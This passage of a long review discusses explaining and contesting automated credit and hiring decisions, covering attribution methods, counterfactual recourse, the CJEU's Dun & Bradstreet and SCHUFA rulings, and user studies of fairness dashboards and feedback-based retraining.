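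Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The group is small, but its answers don't suggest that the profession had a settled method.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would remove the confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation answers the reader's question. On the two credit rules, Shapley values and equally weighted LIME agree perfectly, yet neither helps the applicant. A provider can also shape explanations to look harmless through its choice of model, method and baseline.

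### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can easily answer the applicant's question by removing one mark, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the decision changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries and calculate how many a tester might need. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the tester wants to know whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 queries will detect the effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so a tester needs some idea of which features to test.

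In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) use direct queries to explain a lender's refusal to the applicant. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the refusal. Under rule A, each mark scores 1. Under rule B, each scores 0, so the applicant must change several things at once or cannot reverse the refusal at all.

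They tested this on 5,842 credit records from the scoring company FICO, using logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Of the people the model refused, 41% could reverse the decision by changing one feature, as under rule A. Another 37% had to change at least two together, as under rule B, and 22% could do nothing. The researchers then listed the four features with the highest scores for each person, as a refusal letter might. In 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists, no single listed feature could reverse the decision.

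No single change would help 59% of people, so no list could have done better than 59% on this measure. Still, SHAP named a useful feature for only 23% of people, when 41% had one. The model was linear, the kind that attribution methods handle best. SHAP correctly shows which way each feature pushes a linear model's score, but a person may be unable to change that feature enough, or at all.

Direct queries can also expose faults in the model. On another credit dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100. If only that income changed, it would have to fall by at least 581 for the model to approve the applicant. A list with "monthly income" near the top would look normal to a credit officer, and after seeing it the applicant would probably try to earn more.

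### Models that people can read

The lenders could also print their rules. A rule such as "We refuse people who have both a missed payment and a short credit history" would give the applicant everything the scores leave out, and a tester would spot at once if it wrongly said "or" instead of "and". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are unstable and often unfaithful, and that people should use readable models for important decisions instead.

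Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees but objects that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli instead proposes letting the language model read the documents and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts and the probabilities that connect them. Experts would set up the network in advance. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as employment status, income and residency, and the claimant could challenge a particular fact or connection in the network. The design is untested, and its least certain part is translating ordinary language into the network's fixed categories. If the language model misread a claimant's income, the claimant could at least see the wrong figure.

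Readable models don't remove the need for queries. FICO's records have 43 features in the form that Cheon and colleagues used, and few applicants could work out from 43 weights what to do next.

### Choosing an explanation by the decision it supports

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. Suppose the loan is worth $1,000 to the applicant, clearing a mark costs $700, and the two rules are equally likely. Under rule A, the applicant can get the loan by clearing one mark and ends up $300 better off. Under rule B, the applicant must clear both and ends up $400 worse off. An applicant who doesn't know the rule should do nothing, because trying to get the loan would lose $50 on average. An applicant who knows the rule would gain $300 under rule A and do nothing under rule B, so knowing the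 rule is worth $150 on average. The two scores of 0.5 are worth nothing, because they are the same under both rules.

The proposal has three steps. Researchers first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information. They then measure how much of that information people already use without an explanation. Finally, they test experimentally how much the explanation improves people's decisions. If the first two steps show that there is little to gain, researchers can skip the experiment.

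Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it alone. Highlighting the words that LIME scored highest raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to the explanation's content. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. One could have predicted this from the first two steps, because the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already taken from the text.

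Another task, closer to testing, was to decide from explanations whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed between one and five of the most important features inside the model, and a language model stood in for the human tester. An ideal tester would need only three features to get nearly all the available information. The language model's accuracy kept improving up to five features, but with five it was still only 4 points higher than without an explanation.

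## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too weak. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that had made the assessment. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had to decide in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what such an explanation should enable a person to do.

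CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets people see the data a firm holds about them and, if a decision was automated, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

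### What the firm disclosed

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Neither explained the refusal, and the score even suggested that her credit was very good.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell CK more. The firm went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna, the authority responsible for enforcement, to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the firm had already explained enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

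CK challenged the city's refusal, and the Vienna court hearing her case asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the firm's account was true.

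### What the Court required

The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand, so that she could give her point of view and contest the decision. A mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm also could not excuse itself by saying its system was too complicated to explain.

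The word "actually" meant that the firm had to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the favourable one that CK had seen. The Court was in effect asking for a faithful explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's method of checking for faithfulness.

The Court held that a firm must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This is a reasonable compromise, but it may leave someone like CK depending on an official to check the firm's account for her.

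The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term or require firms to provide one.

### Who has to explain a credit score

Dun & Bradstreet had assessed CK, but the phone company had refused her. The CJEU had put her case on hold until it decided a similar one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In that case, a bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but wouldn't disclose the data it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

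The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ might not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have had to give one and the bank generally would not have had the information.

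Borrowers now have a more specific right under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Article 18(8), in the copy on Lawplayer, entitles consumers to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" from the lender when a credit check involves automated processing of their data. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision. In Germany, the new rules also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. But the directive places the duty on the lender, which may know little about how a credit agency calculated its score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a related right for some high-risk systems.

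### Finding the nearest approval

To compute a counterfactual, a program searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the person's actual input x but receives a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Suppose a lender subtracts twice an applicant's debts from their income and approves the loan if the result is at least €10,000. If an applicant earns €30,000 and owes €12,000, the result is €6,000, which is €4,000 too low. She would get the loan if she earned €4,000 more or owed €2,000 less.

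To compare the two, the program needs a common scale. One option is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between applicants. If income typically varies by €10,000 and debts by €4,000, the pay rise has a distance of 0.4 and the repayment 0.5, so the pay rise is nearer. A combination of earning about €2,440 more and owing €780 less is nearer still, with a straight-line distance of 0.31. If debts varied by €8,000 instead, the repayment alone would have a distance of 0.25 and would be nearer than the pay rise. The advice the applicant gets therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that she never sees.

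Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people understand and contest decisions without anyone having to examine the model's inner workings. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that counterfactuals are enough for contesting a decision, but they acknowledge these strengths. Counterfactuals take little computation, work with any model and make sense to people who know no statistics. They also suit the CJEU's demand for a short, intelligible explanation, and a single one reveals little of the firm's formula. A counterfactual would have shown the applicant facing one of the two credit rules whether they had to meet one threshold or both.

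### When the advice does not work

The smallest change that would get an application approved may be one the applicant can't make. A useful search for recourse leaves out features that people can't change, such as age, and usually gives priority to changing only a few features at once. It should also account for how hard each change is, which differs from person to person. One applicant might get a €4,000 pay rise by making a phone call, while another might need a new degree.

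Features also affect one another. Suppose the applicant would use a quarter of any pay rise to reduce her debts. A rise of about €2,667 would then be enough, because it would also cut her debts by €667, which counts double. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search for the easiest action, taking its knock-on effects into account, instead of the nearest input. This gives better advice, but the program needs a model of how income affects debt, and that model could be wrong too.

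The lender may also replace its model before the applicant has finished following the advice. If she earns €4,000 more by next year but the lender has raised its requirement from €10,000 to €12,000, it will refuse her again. In 2021, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a method for finding recommendations that still work after such changes. A rise of €6,000 would have been safe here, but she would have had to earn the extra €2,000 to guard against a change that might never have happened. The lender could instead promise to honour its old advice for a year.

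### Advice and grounds for complaint

All of this concerns recourse, whereas someone who contests a refusal shouldn't have to change anything about themselves. Huang and Grote point out that recourse is also usually cooperative, but in a dispute the firm may prefer that nobody finds its mistake.

The two purposes require different counterfactuals. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. The first fact gives him useful advice, and the second gives him a reason to demand a new decision. A program that searches only features people can change would never find the counterfactual about race.

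The same could have happened to CK, since the court's expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data involved. A firm that can choose which counterfactual to disclose has a strong incentive to choose the one that offers advice.

### A near twin who got the loan

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that even an honest counterfactual rarely shows that a decision should be reversed. They set aside discrimination and ask whether a decision was wrong by the lender's own standards.

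They start with whether the applicant will repay. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the answer. Since nobody can know the answer in advance, the lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the features the lender considers. The actual decision may match neither, because the lender has only a model's estimate of that chance, based on records that may contain errors.

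This gives four levels at which an applicant might find something wrong:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that may show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true chance was above the threshold | Incorrect data, or equally good models that disagree |
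| Somewhere contestability | The decision for this applicant or someone similar is epistemically wrong | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate for this applicant or someone similar is off, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME score that points the wrong way |

The top two levels don't always match. If a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, it can correctly refuse someone with a 60% chance, even if that person would have repaid.

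The next example extends one of theirs. A lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model's estimates are badly wrong. The model doubles the chance of repaying for people whose true chance is below 50%, and doubles the chance of not repaying for everyone else.

| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision | Epistemically correct decision |
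| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 20% | 40% | Refused | Refuse |
| Ben | 26% | 52% | Approved | Refuse |
| Clara | 74% | 48% | Refused | Approve |
| David | 76% | 52% | Approved | Approve |

Anna is refused a loan and learns that Ben, who is almost identical to her, got one. If similar people should get the same decision, one of these two decisions must be wrong. In this case it is Ben's, and the lender could correct its mistake by refusing him too. Clara was also refused, and she can point to David, who is almost identical to her and got a loan, but in her case the refusal was the mistake. Anna and Clara have the same kind of evidence, and it doesn't show which of them should get the loan.

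Even the first step can fail, because a small difference sometimes matters. A lender may be right to refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a decision tree on German credit records and searched for the smallest single change that would reverse a refusal. One applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so a tester would be right to report this. The tree was only 68% accurate, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The counterfactual was good evidence against the model, but it did not show that this applicant would have repaid.

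### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as which random numbers to start from, and each choice can produce a different model with about the same accuracy. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve her. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

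The split shows that an arbitrary choice decided her case, which seems a good reason for a person to look at it again. It doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the 40 approvals may be the errors. Agreement among all 100 models would also prove little, since they could have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

The second kind, incorrect data, is much simpler. A lender might have an old salary on file, or a court judgment against someone with the same name. If the applicant can prove the mistake, and the lender's own model approves her with the correct data, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its model. A counterfactual is a poor way to find such mistakes. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank told her that a lower ratio would have got her the mortgage, she would notice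 the mistake, because her real ratio is already lower. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual. It would be easier to show her the data and ask whether they are right.

The third kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. For example, a student whom a program flags for cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, even if the models are already ideal. However, this doesn't hold for every decision threshold. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 100 applicants each seem to have a chance of 82%. It approves all of them and 18 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a chance of 90% and the other 50 have a chance of 74%. The lender now approves only the first 50, of whom 5 default,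 and refuses 37 people who would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 18 to 42.

The lender is still better off by its own standard. Requiring an 80% chance of repayment makes sense if a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer, and on that scale the total harm falls from 72 to 57. So the general argument for considering new evidence still holds, but it does not guarantee that fewer people will be wrongly refused. In practice, the lender also usually has no model that can process the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

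Counterfactuals can at least suggest which evidence to look for. Huang and Grote imagine that a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan. The counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Without the counterfactual, he might not have known that his diagnosis was relevant.

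### How much proof an appeal should need

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that standard explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest, and that the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The CJEU's judgment supports part of this. The court confirmed that people can check their own data, but it did not mention competing models, and it treated information about varying the data as a possible way to meet the duty to explain.

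The disagreement is smaller if an appeal has two stages. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only what would justify reviewing it. Under the second standard, Anna and Clara should both get a review, and the reviewer can then find out which of them is a good risk. This seems fairer than expecting applicants to prove their case before anyone reviews it, although a lender would pay for many reviews that change nothing.

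### Letting people test their own suspicions

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. An applicant could submit a limited number of altered applications to the model and see the resulting decisions. This would stop the firm from disclosing only harmless counterfactuals, and applicants could use what they know about their own lives when choosing what to change. It would also let them query the model directly, in a limited way, as researchers recommend for testers.

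Queries are limited because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. But a thorough search for discrimination can require many queries. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both gets them an interview. If each feature has one alternative, there are 7 combinations to test with three features and 1,023 with ten.

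People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. He might not have guessed that his illness had affected his test results. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people access to case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes. This would cost more than sending out automatic explanations, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable.

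A case worker would still have to make sense of what the system produces. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with legal experts. The experts acted as legal adviser to an invented bank that used a model to decide on loans, and judged explanations of the model's decisions. The explanations came from SHAP, from DiCE, which produced several different counterfactuals, and from LORE, which gave a rule for the decision and a rule for getting a different one.

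The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought information was missing. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is close to the standard the CJEU set in CK's case. Nine usable questionnaires and six interviews are too few to show how common these views are. But if specialists in AI and law struggled, most bank customers probably would too.

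### Evidence, and someone to act on it

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) also wants people to have the right to test a system with altered inputs before they go to court. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions and compared the outcomes of the 120 that had ended. People with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those with none won 1 of 11.

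The difference is huge, but Stewart warns that it almost certainly reflects which disputes end up in court. Stewart's method of classifying cases may have widened it further. In borderline cases, people counted as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a strong case could count as evidence of access. Even with full access, people lost six cases against online platforms because US law shields platforms from liability.

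Stewart lists several other ways a challenge can fail after a person receives an explanation. They may be unable to check it, have nowhere to appeal, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win without getting anything corrected. CK's experience was close to the last of these. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to have that ruling enforced when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later.

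## A job recommender checked for bias by recruiters and job seekers

CK saw only her own refusal, but finding out whether a system treats a whole group worse requires comparing many cases. Data scientists usually do this, although the public sometimes notices a pattern after release. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 70 people without a technical background, half of whom worked in human resources (HR) and half of whom were looking for work.

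The researchers checked a recommender that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Such a system doesn't reject anyone, but people may never hear about a suitable job if it isn't recommended to them. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and 34 vacancies so that they could build in unfairness and know where it was. Each vacancy requires 10 to 12 skills from a list of 18, and a candidate's score is the share of those skills that the candidate has. Based on interviews with HR employees, the researchers gave women two fewer skills on average, and did the same to candidates aged 54 or over. If each vacancy's skills are chosen at random from the list, each missing skill lowers a candidate's average score by 1/18. Having two fewer skills therefore lowers women's average score by about 11 percentage points, even though the calculation doesn't use gender.

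The participants saw the results in FairAware, a dashboard the researchers designed with HR experts. Its home page shows the three groups that fare worst. Users can also look up any other group, such as women aged 18 to 33.

### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the recommender shows a vacancy to 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. FairAware has four fairness metrics, and the table shows how each would apply to the women.

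| Metric | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group balance | The group's rate minus the average rate | 30% − 40% = −10 percentage points |
| Impact ratio | The group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group | 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6 |
| Consistency | The share of a candidate's most similar candidates who got the same result, averaged over the group | If 4 of the 5 people most like her got the same result, a woman counts as 0.8 |
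| What-if fairness | The share of candidates whose result would change if only their gender changed | If 6 of the 100 women would get a different result as men, 6% |

An impact ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign of discrimination, so 0.6 would be a clear problem.

FairAware also rescales the four results so that higher is always better, and combines them into one overall score using weights that users set for each metric. Suppose a group's rescaled results are 95, 40, 90 and 95, where the 40 is for the impact ratio. With equal weights, the overall score is 80. If a user gives the impact ratio 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the overall score drops to 56.

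### Why the metrics conflict

Now suppose the vacancy is for a forklift driver, and 50 of the 100 men but only 30 of the 100 women have a licence. The recommender shows the vacancy to everyone with a licence and nobody else. What-if fairness is perfect, because changing someone's gender would not change whether they see the vacancy. Consistency is perfect too, if "similar" means having the same licence status. But the impact ratio is still 0.6.

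The developer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by also showing the vacancy to 10 women without a licence. Those 10 wouldn't see it if they were men, so what-if fairness gets worse. Consistency also falls, because the other 60 women and the 50 men without a licence still don't see the vacancy. Hiding the vacancy from 13 of the licensed men would also bring the ratio above 0.8, but no more women would see it.

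Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, notes that the common metrics for comparing groups cannot all be met when the groups differ in how many people qualify. In the forklift example, the original recommender meets one common definition of fairness because it reaches every qualified man and woman, but it fails the test of equal rates.

Choosing between the metrics means deciding what to do about the missing licences. If employers have mostly paid for men to get them, a recommender that relies on licences continues that inequality. If nobody can do the job without one, suggesting the job to unlicensed women wastes their time. Recruiters and job seekers may know more about this than a data scientist does, so they are worth asking. But they can only help to choose a metric if they understand what it measures.

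### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the metrics

Verheyden and colleagues asked each participant to pick an attribute that mattered to them, such as age, and name the group that fared worst. Of the 70 people, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. The researchers report that time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success, though the people who succeeded were also younger on average. How well people understood the metrics made no significant difference.

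The test was fairly easy because the dashboard displays the scores and participants only had to find the lowest one. The right answer also depended on the weights each participant had chosen. The result shows that most participants could read the dashboard, but it doesn't show that they would have found the planted unfairness without it.

The researchers measured understanding with the same nine questions before and after the tasks. The median score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the questions twice, since no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard in between. Some of the low scores may reflect low effort, as when one person, asked to justify an answer, wrote "because it is very clear".

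Multiple-choice questions alone would have made participants seem to understand the impact ratio better than they did. Before the tasks, 40 people picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list, but 16 of them scored zero on the next question, which asked them to explain the term in their own words.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of it correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26), and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). HR employees did no better than job seekers. A developer therefore can't find reliable testers by asking who feels confident. Adding short quiz questions to the dashboard, as Verheyden and colleagues suggest, seems easy and sensible. A question could ask whether the overall score would rise or fall if a group's balance got worse.

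In the last task, people had to find out what else might have contributed to the bias. FairAware has a causal graph for this, which links attributes with arrows that are thicker for stronger links. Only ten people used it. Users could also mark an arrow as unacceptable, but this changed nothing on the other pages. Changing the metric weights changes the overall score but not the recommender. In the earlier example, a user could raise the score from 56 to 80 without any more women seeing a vacancy. FairAware therefore lets people inspect a system, and would become part of a feedback loop only if a developer acted on what they found.

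### Retraining on everyone's judgement or on one person's

Taka and colleagues did use feedback to retrain models in their loan study, in which people marked decisions as unfair and changed the weights of features. The results reported earlier came from pooled models, retrained on everyone's feedback. The researchers also trained a personal model for each participant, using only that person's feedback.

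The table compares the two for the second round, when people could see the effect of their corrections. It includes a metric that FairAware doesn't have, the average odds difference, which is ideally zero. This is the average of two gaps in approval rates between groups, one among applicants who repaid without difficulty and the other among those who did not.

| Second round, unfair marks and new weights | Before | Pooled model | Personal models, average |
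| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Impact ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.53 | about 0.64 |
| Average odds difference, gender | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Average odds difference, age | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Pooling made the model clearly less fair by these measures, while the typical personal model changed little and even improved slightly on the last one. In the first round, pooling had tended to produce the larger improvements. It may magnify whatever most people's feedback has in common, whether that makes the model more or less fair. Taka and colleagues also note that everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones. The pooled training data therefore contained repeated cases, possibly with contradictory labels.

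The results for the personal models varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. In the first round, about a quarter of participants made the impact ratio for gender worse. Personal models are useful for finding such disagreements, but a lender can't run a separate credit model for every critic and has to combine their views.

Taka and colleagues consider discarding feedback that makes the model less fair, but recognise that what counts as bad feedback depends on the metric. In the first round, almost everyone's feedback reduced the average odds difference for gender, while most people's increased it for marital status and age. A developer who used one of these figures to decide whose feedback to keep would again be choosing the definition of fairness alone, which the feedback was meant to prevent.

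### A loan model that refused foreigners

A larger study had already found that people's corrections conflicted with one another. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) showed 388 people the decisions of a model trained on a financial company's loan records. The impact ratio for foreigners compared with citizens was 0.854 in the records but 0.718 in the model's decisions, so training had made the inequality worse.

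The participants could mark decisions as fair or unfair and suggest new weights for the features, and 230 of them changed weights. When the researchers averaged all the suggestions, the impact ratio rose to 0.814, just above the usual threshold. But when they applied each person's suggestions separately, 115 people's changes raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and the other 115 people's changes lowered it, to an average of 0.63.

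For the pooled result, the researchers averaged the suggested weights separately for each application, kept the original weights for applications that nobody had edited, and measured the ratio on the same set of applications. The result therefore shows only which way people's corrections moved the ratio. The procedure did not produce a model that would treat new foreign applicants more fairly.

People marked a larger share of foreigners' applications than of citizens' as unfair, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But 58% of all the marks were on citizens whom the model had approved. If the researchers had reversed every marked decision, as Taka and colleagues did, more than half of the reversals would have refused citizens, and the ratio could have improved mainly because citizens did worse.

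The most useful finding for a tester is that the two groups of 115 did not differ significantly in the weights they gave to nationality, but did differ over other features, such as the credit risk level and the type of loan. A developer who checked only the weight of nationality would have missed that people could make the model less fair to foreigners through other features, which affected foreigners and citizens differently.

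### Criteria written by the people affected

A developer can't tell from a mark of "unfair" which kind of fairness the person has in mind. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, therefore had 18 people without AI training write their own fairness criteria for a credit model. Each person first described fairness in ordinary words. A researcher then helped them turn the description into something measurable, and they saw how the model did when measured by it. The sessions took about 95 minutes on average, compared with 20 minutes for giving feedback in the two loan studies.

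The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard metric unchanged, but only two of these concerned a legally protected attribute. One of the others required the model to recognise creditworthy people equally often whether or not they had skilled jobs. Participants also defined the groups differently from experts. In credit rating, experts usually protect applicants under 25, while one participant wanted to protect those over 65 as well.

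Some people wanted several kinds of fairness at once. One person required that changing someone's gender never alter the result, and also that men and women receive good ratings equally often. A recommender that considered only the forklift licence would meet the first requirement but not the second. Most people allowed some deviation from perfect fairness, usually up to 20%.

The largest group of criteria, 18 of the 47, concerned which features the model may use and how much they may count. Ten of those criteria banned certain features. One person, for example, banned gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Another asked about such data, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?"

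The researchers recruited a small sample through a university, but the study suggests that people can give precise feedback on fairness if they have enough time and help. A developer can test the criteria in their feedback directly, without guessing what someone meant by dragging a slider.

### What happens when a model leaves gender out

Banning a feature everywhere can be too crude. *FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer screening, where gender is a good reason to choose between prostate and breast screening but a bad reason to refuse screening. The tool approximates a neural network with a decision tree that an expert can read. The expert deletes the unfair branch, and the tool uses the edited tree to relabel the training data and retrain the network. The researchers have not yet tested this with users. The tool also lacks fairness metrics, so an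 expert can judge the result only by inspecting another tree.

A ban can also fail to prevent discrimination. Researchers call the idea behind it "fairness through unawareness", which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines as not explicitly using protected attributes in decisions. But other features, called proxies, may carry the same information, so a model can treat groups differently without data on who belongs to them.

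The job recommender satisfies this definition of fairness. It never uses gender, yet women get fewer suggestions because their records list fewer skills. A what-if test that changed only the gender in a record would detect no bias, because the listed skills would stay the same. Whether the skills are an unfair stand-in for gender depends on facts outside the data. If women have the skills but leave them off their profiles, the recommender is underrating them. If they lack the skills, the cause of the inequality lies outside the recommender, and changing it may not be the best remedy.

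*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) shows that even a logically correct explanation can hide a proxy for a protected attribute such as gender. Each explanation lists a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision, so anyone with the same features would get the same decision. In the paper's example, a model rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last credit, his wish to buy a car and his being single, but not his gender. However, the data contain no single women who wanted to buy a car, so the explanation can apply only to men.

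They also prove that when a stand-in exists, two models can make the same decision for every real applicant, even though only one of them depends on gender. Suppose one lender approves single people who want a car loan, and another approves single men who want one. If no single woman ever applies for a car loan, both lenders approve exactly the same people. Changing the gender on an application would reveal a problem only at the second lender.

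Sonna and Grastien conclude that the usual test for bias is inadequate, and their definition would count both models as biased. That seems right for judging how the lenders have treated people so far. But it still matters which rule a lender uses, because the pattern comes from one dataset and a real lender will probably meet a single woman who wants a car eventually. The first lender would approve her and the second would refuse her.

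### Women's colleges in the explanation

An ordinary explanation may clearly show a stand-in for gender and still not alert anyone. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people in the United States. They took real records of small loans, added an invented gender for each borrower and skewed the outcomes against women. Some participants worked with a model that used gender, and others with one that used the borrower's college, which was sometimes a women's college.

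All participants judged ten applicants with the help of the model's predictions, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. People were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but the chart made no significant difference when it included the college instead.

With both models, people who saw the charts approved fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Some seem to have taken the chart as information about the applicant. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". A developer who measured only accuracy would have counted the charts as a success, because by the researchers' estimate they made people's decisions more accurate. But the invented data made women more likely to pay late, so following the model's bias often led to the right decision.

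The researchers then told everyone that the model approved women much less often than men. Some of those who had seen colleges also learned which ones were associated with women. This made the college model's unfairness much easier to recognise for people with charts, and they approved more women than before. Their decisions were still not significantly more equal than those of people who had received neither charts nor warnings, so the warning seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. But the combination of charts and warnings did help people recognise the fault, which matters more for testing than deciding individual loans well.

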